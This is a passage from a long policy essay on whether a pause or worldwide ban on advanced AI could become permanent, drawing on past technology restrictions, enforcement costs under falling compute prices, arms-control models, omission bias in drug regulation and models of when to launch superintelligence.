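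In a 2022 essay on slowing down AI, AI Impacts co-founder Katja Grace listed valuable technologies, including geoengineering, human cloning and some vaccines, that seemed to be advancing far more slowly than they could because of worries about safety or ethics. She also pointed out that people pursue very few of the technologies they could build, so leaving one alone is not unusual.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where somebody expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Besides nuclear power, Heninger investigated geoengineering to cool the planet and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that trillions of dollars were at stake in each of those.

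In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa concludes from the three cases that social norms matter most when enforceable rules back them up, and that stopping people from using a technology also slows its improvement, because builders get less practice. Opponents of geoengineering can say that nobody has shown it to be safe, partly because they have prevented the experiments. The 1973 ban on supersonic flight had much the same effect.

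Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone had a strong incentive to develop these technologies. Society would gain from cleaner air or an earlier vaccine, but no single company could collect most of that value. Golden Rice fits this pattern, since its inventors wanted poor farmers to have it without paying a licence fee. AI differs because its developers can charge for what they build.

The surveys also have a selection problem, because technologies that nobody built leave little trace, while weapons that arms control failed to stop are easy to see. Maas concludes that people underestimate how often restraint happens. People may also assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

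The list of 160 cases is a good reason to distrust the claim that technology can't be stopped, but it doesn't show how often attempts at restraint succeed, since nobody has counted the attempts that failed. It also doesn't distinguish restraint from sensible decisions to drop bad ideas. Some of the apparent successes may have prevented nothing, because the abandoned designs would never have worked.

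Supersonic flight and psychedelic medicine are well known as restricted technologies because people remembered them and campaigned for their return. Lists of such technologies probably omit any idea that a rule stopped so early that nobody developed it or complained about its loss. The known cases are therefore likely to make restrictions look more reversible than they are, which matters especially to someone who fears permanent stagnation. Scientists often rediscover valuable ideas independently, which limits this bias by an unknown amount.

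### How far the restrictions were to blame

The table compares the five cases. The judgments in the last column are rough, since most of these technologies faced several obstacles at once.

| Technology | Where it was restricted | How long it stalled | Role of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | United States, with separate bans in some other countries | More than 30 years with almost no new construction | Large, alongside poor management, weak demand and high interest rates |
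| Supersonic flight over land | United States and many other countries | 53 years and counting | Decisive in law, but fuel costs might have kept airlines away regardless |
| Golden Rice | Country by country | 21 years before its first approval for farming, then stopped again in 2024 | Secondary at first, the main cause since about 2017 |
| Project Orion | Nearly worldwide | More than 60 years | One of several causes |
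| Psychedelic medicine | Nearly worldwide | About 15 years without American human studies, and about 30 before trials in patients revived | Large, although the research was already in decline |

The only clear case of a restriction stopping an otherwise ready technology is Golden Rice in recent years. Regulation doesn't explain everything that went wrong with nuclear power or supersonic jets, which weakens them as evidence for the dangers of over-caution. They are also weaker evidence that a law could halt AI, because a law might not have stopped them if they had been cheap and profitable.

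Two of the restrictions were nearly worldwide, and neither has proved irreversible. Psychedelic research resumed while the 1971 convention was still in force, because the convention had always allowed scientific use and because doctors and patients wanted the drugs enough to spend years working through the permit process. The test ban has no exception for spacecraft and no end date, but any member can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Orion remains unbuilt largely because no government has wanted the ship enough to withdraw, whereas several governments already regard advanced AI as vital to their security.

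## Could a worldwide ban last, and what would enforce it?

A worldwide ban on advanced AI could cause permanent stagnation only if governments enforced it tightly. Otherwise someone would eventually build the forbidden systems and the ban would fail. Europe's history suggests that a restriction is hard to keep up when a rival state can ignore it. To stop everyone for centuries, governments may need an authority so powerful that nobody can remove it, even after the reasons for the ban have gone.

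Matthew Barnett argues that governments couldn't safely stay between these extremes, because a ban would need more enforcement every year to remain equally effective.

### Why enforcement would have to keep growing

Barnett compares breaking an AI ban to becoming a tax haven. Governments could collect more tax on capital if they all kept their rates high, but some undercut the others to attract money. A country that broke an AI ban might gain far more than any tax haven. At first, only governments and very large companies could afford to break it, but cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms would keep lowering the cost of training a given system until small groups could afford it too. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary computers. Barnett concludes, with some uncertainty, that a ban lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

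His figures date from 2023. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale and compared their scores with the computing used to train them. Their central estimate is that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, with a range from no improvement to a factor of 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six. Cheaper hardware adds a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to an estimate cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

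The table applies these rates for ten years to a system that costs $1 billion to train today.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Share of today's computing needed after ten years | Cost after ten years, with cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|
| None | All of it | $73 million |
| Factor of 2 | About one thousandth | $71,000 |
| Factor of 3 | About one 59,000th | $1,200 |
| Factor of 6 | About one 60 millionth | $1.20 |

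The last figure is hard to believe, which is a reason to doubt that such a fast rate could last ten years. But even a factor of two would bring the system within reach of a small business.

In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues accept much of this argument. The treaty would require any group of more than 16 top-end AI chips to be in a monitored facility. They concede that if algorithms improve threefold every year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks by the same factor. At that rate, the limit would have to fall below a single chip in less than three years. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

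They would therefore restrict research into better algorithms as well. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so inspectors could interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. This would spare ordinary computer users but require policing what scientists study and publish. Matthew Barnett objects that governments would suppress what people normally consider free speech.

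### Whether algorithms would improve as fast under a ban

The table assumes that a ban on large training runs would not slow research on algorithms. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give good reasons to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed the main innovations from small models one at a time and added estimates for those they couldn't test, but could explain less than a 100-fold improvement.

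Most of the missing improvement appears only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a modest advantage over its predecessor in small training runs and a far bigger one in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about twentyfold for very small runs over a decade, less than hardware did. Limits on computing might therefore slow algorithmic progress, because researchers couldn't use innovations that need large scale and might never notice them.

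If a ban held algorithms to a twentyfold improvement over ten years, the billion-dollar system would still cost about $3.6 million at the end. That is too much for most individuals, though many companies could afford it. The experiments used tiny models and covered innovations only up to 2023, so they leave out newer "reasoning" models. Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test whether progress depends on scale.

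Researchers would also adapt to a ban. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that AI capabilities might stagnate if computing stopped growing, but that people might then concentrate on getting more out of small training runs, as university laboratories do now. Fewer people would be working on the problem, however, and Heninger argues that progress slows when money and talent leave a field. A ban could therefore plausibly hold for decades with moderate enforcement. The case that it could last for centuries is much weaker, because even slow improvement adds up and nobody knows how little computing a dangerous system needs. It may be very little, since the human brain runs on about 12 watts.

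### Who could end each kind of pause

Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is more likely to become permanent than a leading developer's own pause, and an international prohibition more likely still, mainly because each step leaves fewer places where AI development can continue.

A leading developer that pauses might persuade the first competitor that catches up to pause too, but the pause will end as more companies reach the same level. Bostrom notes that the leaders are currently only a few months ahead, if anyone is clearly ahead. The pause could last somewhat longer than the lead, because followers learn from the leader's discoveries and slow down when those discoveries stop. In the model of two rival countries in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a leader that is six months ahead can halt for about 12 months before its rival catches up.

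Officials or legislators must act to end a government moratorium, and they may fear blame for what happens next. But progress abroad puts pressure on them to lift it, and their own citizens can see what other countries gain from AI. Bostrom thinks a rule that allows development once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that officials could define the standards precisely enough.

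An international ban would remove the pressure from foreign competitors, but Bostrom sees an advantage in inspections that cover military projects. They could prevent governments from moving AI work into secret laboratories, which a national moratorium might encourage. He worries, however, that enforcement could drift toward global totalitarianism. If enforcement were weak, AI development would continue only in the least cooperative countries. He is more favorable to a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors check that their biggest data centers are idle.

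### Arms control without a world government

Supporters of a ban reply that rival governments have policed dangerous technologies without creating a world state. In the first START treaty, signed in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

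AI chips may be easier to control than many weapons. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI points out that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, using memory and machines from a handful of suppliers. New chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature, and most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers. Barnett therefore thinks governments should prevent dangerous training runs, which may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips, rather than wait until they have to control finished models that can run on a few.

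Peter Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress and the creation of dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse, whereas a government that refuses inspections can later accept them. If he is right, a ban that starts early could be less intrusive than one that starts late. But any later government that wanted to keep the ban in place could still use the equipment for tracking chips, and Barnett notes that slowing AI and halting it require largely the same infrastructure.

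Gan's model shows why an agreement might break down long before it became permanent. In the main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1. A country that secretly resumes development gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time and 1 if it does. On average, a country gains nothing by cheating if its rival has at least a 32 percent chance of detecting it in time.

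At the start of the pause, a country has 12 months to detect its rival's cheating before it loses its lead. But computing power doubles every six months in the example, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a cheater could catch up. After two years, the country has less than six months to detect cheating. Faster inspections are more expensive, and after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

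Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates aren't forecasts. A treaty that also limited the growth of computing would push them back. Still, a pause between rivals could easily need more and more inspection to survive, which is a version of Matthew Barnett's point.

Arms-control treaties can also expire, as the last START treaty did in February 2026. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is closer to what Bostrom fears, since it took effect in 1970 for 25 years and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. But North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. The treaty has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for more than half a century without a world government, but it hasn't stopped every country determined to build them.

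### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom gave the best-known argument for much stronger enforcement. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited power to prevent crimes before they happen, no one can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have such varied motives that a few would use almost any weapon.

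The paper describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software screens the recordings, and officers intervene if someone seems to be preparing a catastrophe. Bostrom did not recommend building this system, all things considered. He argued that, to the extent the hypothesis is likely to be true, it gives a reason to want the ability to carry out such surveillance. He also discussed the danger that a government would abuse it.

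AI would be a black ball of this kind if anyone could train a catastrophic system on a home computer. Frontier AI still needs huge data centers, so a ban today wouldn't require everyone to wear a surveillance tag. As training costs fall, however, enforcing a long ban could gradually require surveillance closer to the panopticon.

Some critics reply that defenses such as vaccines can make a dangerous invention survivable without surveillance. They add that a government with total surveillance might use it to stay in power and do little about the original danger. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as more random than it is. Researchers could map possible technologies and identify the dangerous ones before anyone builds them. That would allow narrower controls, but the map might be wrong about which technologies to forbid.

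Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule could create the people it is supposed to stop. The effect is named after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence of how often this happens, but if oppression does increase the number of people who want to destroy civilization, even very effective surveillance might not make the world safer.

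### How long a global dictatorship could endure

Even if enforcing a ban produced a global dictatorship, as Thiel fears, the ban would be permanent only if the dictatorship lasted. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes have tended to soften when a leader dies and less committed successors take over, as happened after Stalin and Mao. People in such regimes could also see that freer countries were richer. A world government would remove that comparison, and new technology might make dissent easier to detect or help leaders live longer. Caplan guessed that a totalitarian world government had a 5 percent chance of emerging within the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand.

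A dictatorship would have to be extremely stable to last a thousand years. With a 1 percent chance of collapse each year, it would have an even chance of lasting about 70 years, about as long as the Soviet Union did, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand. Its yearly chance of collapse would have to be about 0.07 percent for it to have an even chance of lasting that long.

Advanced AI could give a regime the stability to maintain a worldwide ban. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI systems could preserve a regime's goals exactly and carry them out for millions of years or more. Such a regime would not have a succession problem or depend on officials who might lose faith. But a regime that enforced a ban on advanced AI against itself as well could not use these systems. It could still use existing AI for surveillance.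 A regime could also secretly exempt itself from the ban, but then technology would stagnate for everyone except its rulers.

Scher and colleagues give a related answer to the charge of authoritarianism. They accept that governments could misuse chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers, and suggest shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. But they think racing ahead is more dangerous, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence might gain power that nobody could challenge. This argument is strong if superintelligence is near, but less reassuring about a ban that continues long after that danger has declined.

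### What would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would be how fast algorithms improve when computing stays fixed, because that affects how long governments could rely on chip controls alone. Researchers could measure this by giving teams the same small budget each year and testing how capable their best models become. If algorithms improved twentyfold per decade and hardware kept improving at its present rate, the cost of a billion-dollar system would take about 20 years to fall to $10,000. At the central estimate from Ho and colleagues, it would take less than six.

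Trial inspections could show whether rivals can verify a ban without revealing more than they are willing to. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating may also expose military secrets. The United States and China could test inspections at a few data centers without agreeing to halt anything. If inspectors could count chips and confirm how they were being used without learning much else, a long ban would seem less likely to need a world state.

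A short trial cannot show whether governments could restrict research for generations without watching scientists ever more closely. Governments have kept some nuclear research secret for decades, but most of it had few civilian uses. AI research overlaps with ordinary software and statistics, so the people enforcing a ban would repeatedly have to decide which new ideas were too dangerous to study.

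## Errors of omission and commission in regulation

Officials may keep AI restrictions they should lift if they fear errors of commission, such as approving a dangerous system, more than equally harmful errors of omission, such as blocking a useful one.

The usual reason to expect regulators to be over-cautious is that only one of the two errors has identifiable victims. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market foundation FEE, makes this argument about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, newspapers can report who died and blame the agency. If it blocks a drug that works, patients die of their disease and go to an "invisible graveyard", because nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved.

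Politicians respond to the victims they can see. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, David Seidman (1977) quotes an FDA commissioner who said that Congress had held more hearings criticizing drug approvals than the agency could count, but that the agency could not find one in its history about a failure to approve a drug.

People harmed by a delay are sometimes visible too. In 1988, AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters because they knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for. Patients who might benefit from a future AI's discoveries have no specific treatment to demand.

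### The vaccination experiments

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. Participants gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

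Someone who only wanted the child to survive would accept a vaccine risk of up to 9 in 10,000, but most answers were well below that. The reluctant participants would accept about 5 in 10,000 on average, and some would accept no risk at all. A parent who refuses a vaccine with a risk of 6 in 10,000 leaves the child facing a risk of 10 in 10,000. *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov, Baron and Sunstein, 2012), a reprint of the study, adds that people became even more reluctant when told that the vaccine endangered only a particular "risk group". No test could show whether their child belonged to that group, so the information did not change the child's chances.

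*Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (1994), by Asch, Baron and colleagues, reports a study of real decisions, based on 200 surveys mailed to readers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Parents who rejected the vaccine showed more omission bias. But they were also more likely to think the vaccine was more dangerous than the disease, which would explain their choice without any bias.

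Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb questioned the whole line of research in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (2003). They gave 103 students and 192 other adults a choice in which the vaccine was as risky as the disease. Omission bias should lead most people to refuse such a vaccine, but a clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate.

The evidence is better for moral judgments. In a 1991 experiment, participants read about a tennis player named John who hopes his opponent will eat a salad dressing that makes him ill. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In the other, the opponent orders it before John can speak, and John says nothing. Ten of the 33 participants thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and none thought he behaved worse when he kept quiet. Feldman, Jamison and Yay later repeated the experiment with 313 people, who also judged the recommendation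 more harshly.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combines 21 samples from 13 articles. On average, people judged harmful actions 0.45 standard deviations more harshly than harmful omissions (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). If ratings follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people judging an action would rate it worse than the average rating for the matching omission. The effect was weaker for decisions than for judgments of morality and blame, and there was some sign that journals had favored positive results.

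These findings suggest that officials may be over-cautious even if they have no omission bias themselves. If an official expects the public to blame her more for a bad approval than for a bad refusal, she protects her career by refusing.

### When treating the errors differently is reasonable

Many people believe that doing harm is morally worse than allowing it. They think a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. This is a considered moral view rather than a mistake about probabilities.

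This view doesn't explain the vaccine results very well, because the same child faces both risks. Nobody is sacrificing one child for another, and a parent who refuses the vaccine gives her own child a worse chance. The view applies better to drugs that cure some people and injure others, although each patient may still have better prospects with the drug than without it.

The view that doing harm is worse than allowing it doesn't clearly favor caution by regulators. The FDA allows a company to do harm when it approves a bad drug, but it actively stops a willing patient from taking a good drug when it blocks one. Someone who holds this view could therefore object more strongly to a ban on useful AI than to a failure to ban dangerous AI. A defender of the ban can answer that patients agree to take a drug, whereas a catastrophe caused by AI would kill people who never agreed to the risk, and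 governments have a special duty to protect them.

### Peltzman's study of the 1962 drug law

In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law had reduced the number of new chemical compounds sold as drugs from 41 a year to 16, according to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021).

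Peltzman tested whether the missing 25 drugs would have been useless. He reasoned that if drug companies had been fooling doctors, demand for a new drug would fall once doctors had some experience of it. But demand for drugs launched before 1962 was about the same after four years. He concluded that the 1962 law saved patients roughly $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300 million to $400 million through fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million through weaker competition. The net loss was comparable to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

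Peltzman's method assumes that doctors eventually learn which drugs work. At a 1973 Senate hearing, Senator Gaylord Nelson cited a drug that doctors often prescribed, although most experts thought they should rarely use it. Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, add that Peltzman may have overstated the law's costs by blaming it for the entire fall in new drugs. Companies may have run out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide may have made them more careful even without a new law.

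A comparison with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971, helps separate these causes. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen threefold without the law, as Britain's did, then the law cut it roughly in half again. This is good evidence that the law held back new drugs, but it doesn't show how many of those drugs patients needed.

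Nelson also challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that was available in Britain but not in the United States. Peltzman had mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol turned out to seriously damage some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The absence of these drugs from the US market, one of the best-known supposed errors of omission, was therefore at least partly fortunate.

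The FDA eventually became faster. Seidman reports that it approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because a single sceptical official could block them. The pharmacologist William Wardell then listed specific drugs that British patients had and Americans lacked, and the agency found this more persuasive than Peltzman's totals. A 1992 law let the FDA collect fees from companies to speed up reviews, and the median review time for high-priority drugs fell from 14.9 months in 1993 to 6.7 months in 2003.

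Danzon and Keuffel cite an estimate by the economist Mary Olson that faster drug approval increased reports of fatal drug reactions by 61 to 83 percent. Measured in years of life, this harm reduced the net benefit of faster approval by only about 8 percent, though that figure depends on an uncertain estimate of how much the new drugs lengthened lives. By the 1990s, the United States no longer lagged behind Europe in launching major drugs. A cautious regulator can therefore change course, though in this case it took about three decades.

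### How strict should a drug trial be?

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that doesn't work or by rejecting one that does. For a trial of a given size, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. Regulators usually set the threshold for approval so that no more than 2.5 percent of ineffective drugs would pass a trial, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which threshold would harm patients least.

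An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) gives the details for pancreatic cancer. They measured harm on a scale from 0, meaning none, to 1, meaning death. Taking an ineffective drug with side effects scored 0.07, and having pancreatic cancer scored 0.71, so withholding a drug that worked was about ten times as bad as approving one that didn't. They also assumed that half of the drugs entering such trials work. Leaving aside harm during the trial itself, the average harm per patient is then

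½ × 0.07 × *a* + ½ × 0.71 × *r*

where *a* is the share of ineffective drugs that the trial approves and *r* is the share of effective drugs that it rejects. The table applies this to a trial with 1,027 patients in each group, the size they found best.

| Threshold | Ineffective drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected | Average harm per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 2.5 percent | 19 percent | 0.069 |
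| Best for pancreatic cancer | 27.9 percent | 1.2 percent | 0.014 |

The usual threshold of 2.5 percent does almost five times as much harm, nearly all of it by rejecting drugs that work. The 2019 paper puts the best threshold for pancreatic cancer between 23.9 and 27.8 percent. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs work. If only one in ten did, the best threshold for a trial of this size would be between 8 and 9 percent, still well above the usual one.

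Montazerhodjat and Lo found the usual threshold too strict for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases they studied but too lenient for the other five, including diabetes and prostate cancer, for which the best threshold was about 1.2 percent. They also note that the convention came from other industries, especially manufacturing. The results show that one rule fits different diseases badly, but they don't show that officials are afraid of blame. The convention is hard to displace. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2026 allows newer statistical methods, but the first approach it proposes still starts from the rate of false approvals, as *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) points out.

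### Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against a possible harm before they are certain of it. In its weak form, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. As the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* explains, the strong form also covers lesser dangers and reverses the burden of proof, so anyone who wants to do something risky must first show that it is safe.

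The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, a regulator may cause deaths by approving a drug or by refusing it. Applied to AI, the principle would forbid building superintelligence, because nobody can prove that it is safe. It would also forbid a long ban, because nobody can prove that humanity would survive other dangers without advanced AI, or that the ban would ever end.

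Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain of the same size. They also trust nature too much, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, neglect probabilities, and forget that regulation has side effects. These habits don't all favor restricting AI. Human extinction has never happened, so it is hard to picture, and people who use an AI model every day would feel its withdrawal as a loss.

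Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, responds to the claim that the principle gives no guidance by arguing that it makes companies investigate the risks of their products. Drug regulation already works this way, and it hasn't paralyzed medicine. This is a good answer, but deciding who must provide the evidence doesn't settle how much is enough, which depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

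### The reversal test applied to AI

People may also favor a policy simply because it is already in place. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to detect this status quo bias. If someone thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some quantity, they should explain why the present level is the best one. Bostrom and Ord's example was human intelligence, which many people would not want to raise or lower.

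The test could be applied to the speed of AI progress. Someone who opposes changing the speed in one direction should say whether changing it in the other would be good. Supporters of a halt and supporters of faster progress can both answer easily. The test is hardest for people who like the present speed, because that speed results from competition, investment and the supply of chips, and nobody chose it to balance safety against benefits.

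People who oppose both slowing down and speeding up AI development may still have good reasons. Bostrom and Ord accept that the cost of making a change, or the risk that it goes badly, can justify leaving things alone. A country might reasonably fear that slowing down would let a less careful rival take the lead, and that speeding up would leave too little time for safety research.

An extended version of the test accounts for the disruption that change can cause. In Bostrom and Ord's story, a poison in the water makes everyone slightly less intelligent, so people use gene therapy to make up the difference. Years later the poison disappears, which will leave everyone more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to prevent this, so it is hard to see why raising intelligence would have been undesirable before the poisoning.

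The same kind of story can test either side of the AI debate:

- A chip shortage slows AI, and governments pay for extra factories to restore its old speed. When the shortage ends, AI will advance faster than before unless they close the extra factories. Someone who would leave them open should ask why they oppose faster AI now.
- A discovery speeds AI up, and governments limit computing to restore the old speed. The discovery then turns out to have a flaw that makes it useless, so AI advances more slowly than before unless they lift the limits. Someone who would leave the limits in place should ask why they oppose slower AI now.

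Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is much less informative about a permanent ban. They acknowledge that it is less decisive for very large changes, and someone can consistently want AI to advance a little more slowly without wanting it to stop. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than they recognize.

### Why the bias may run the other way for AI

The FDA earns nothing from a successful drug, so its officials might be too cautious. An American company mostly decides for itself whether to train a frontier model, because no comparable agency makes that decision. Its incentives are very different from the FDA's, since it can profit from a successful model.

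In a hypothetical case, a new AI system would be worth $1 trillion to the world if it worked safely, and its developer would keep $100 billion of that. A disaster would cost the world $10 trillion, but the developer could lose only the $500 billion it is worth. Launching is good for the world on average if the chance of disaster is below about 9 percent, but good for the developer if the chance is below about 17 percent. Between those figures, a developer that cares only about money would launch a system that the world would be better off without.

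Developers can also be too cautious. If this developer could keep only $20 billion, it would refuse any risk above about 4 percent. Excess caution is more of a problem for products like Golden Rice, which earn their makers little, than for AI. The leaders of AI companies have some reason for care because they would die in an extinction too, but they will accept more risk if they weigh only their own lives than if they count everyone's.

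Governments can compare a rival's newest AI models with their own, whereas a patient doesn't know which drug she never received. This makes one kind of error of omission very visible to officials, and fear of falling behind would push them toward approval.

Even in drug regulation, people disagreed about which pressure on the FDA was stronger. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told senators that industry put a thousand times more pressure on the agency than consumer groups did. An AI regulator would face companies with far more money than drug companies have, and possibly a president who wanted to win an AI race.

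Omission bias could also change direction once a ban was in force. AI development can now continue without a government decision, but a ban requires one, so the bias could delay a ban that governments need. Under a ban, keeping it would be the omission and someone could be blamed for lifting it, so the same bias could make governments slow to end the ban when they no longer need it.

### An error that nobody can learn from

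Drug regulation improved partly through its mistakes. Thalidomide led to stricter testing, and the delays that followed led to faster reviews. No one could correct an error of commission that caused human extinction, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares don't want to rely on trial and error.

A regulator could be much stricter about such errors without being biased, because the drug calculation itself recommends a strict threshold if false approvals are worse than false rejections. Suppose a safety test distinguishes safe AI systems from dangerous ones as well as the pancreatic cancer trial distinguishes effective drugs from ineffective ones. Suppose also that half of the systems are dangerous, and that wrongly approving a system is 100 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. The best threshold would let through only about 1 in 850 dangerous systems, but it would also reject about 58 percent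 of the safe ones. Critics who counted only the rejections might easily conclude that an unbiased regulator using this threshold was irrational.

This argument applies only to systems that have a real possibility of causing extinction. For a model that could at worst help people commit fraud, the harms from the two errors are much closer in size, and officials can learn from their mistakes. Applying the same extreme threshold to every model would repeat the mistake of using one standard for every disease.

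### What would show a bias among AI regulators

Montazerhodjat and Lo show how to work backwards from a regulator's rule to the values it implies. A conventional trial with a 90 percent chance of approving an effective drug makes sense for a disease with a severity of only about 0.02, less than a third of the harm they assigned to side effects. Researchers could do something similar for AI if regulators published a risk estimate with each decision. An official who refuses every system with more than a 1 percent chance of disaster treats a wrong approval as 99 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Legislators could then ask whether that ratio is reasonable for the kind of disaster involved.

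Inconsistent ratios would be better evidence of bias than high ones. If officials refused a new model with a 1 percent risk but left an equally useful older one on the market with a 2 percent risk, they would be favoring the status quo. Researchers could also give officials the same imaginary case in two forms, as a request to approve a system and as a request to lift a ban on it. Officials should give the same answer to both if the risks, benefits and costs of the change are identical.

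Officials could check their risk estimates for smaller harms against later outcomes. If they gave each of 200 systems a 5 percent chance of a serious incident and allowed them all, about ten should have one. Two incidents would suggest that the officials overestimated the danger, and 25 would suggest that they underestimated it. Systems they refused would be harder to judge, but another country might have allowed some of them, just as British patients took drugs that the FDA had not approved. These comparisons could not directly test an estimate of extinction risk.

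Recording how quickly rules tighten and loosen would also be useful, in case they ratchet tighter as American nuclear rules did. If an AI regulator imposed limits within weeks of an incident but took years to relax them after equally strong evidence of safety, that would suggest a bias toward restriction, unless relaxing them by mistake would do enough extra harm to justify the delay. A regulator that waived rules whenever a rival country released a better model would show the opposite bias.

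Almost none of the information needed to measure whether officials are biased toward keeping AI restrictions is available yet. The American government's two interventions in the summer of 2026 ended within weeks, which doesn't support the idea that officials cling to restrictions, but two cases are far too few to measure a bias. The government's tests of frontier models are classified, so outsiders can't compare its estimates of risk with its decisions.

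## How long is it worth waiting?

Even an unbiased official would have to decide when a pause had gone on long enough. Each extra year gives researchers time to make AI safer but also prolongs everyone's exposure to background risk, the chance of death or catastrophe from other causes. In simple mathematical models of this trade-off, the best choice ranges from launching immediately to waiting for decades, and much of the difference comes from whose survival is included.

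### Bostrom's model for people now alive

In his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, so he compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it.

The simplest version of his model offers two choices, launching now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

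(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent. The model also assumes that everyone gets the new medicine. If only one person in ten got it, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the threshold would fall to 77 percent.

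Governments could also launch later, when AI is safer. Bostrom therefore adds a rate of safety progress, the fraction by which research reduces the remaining risk each year. The best wait, in years, is then

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

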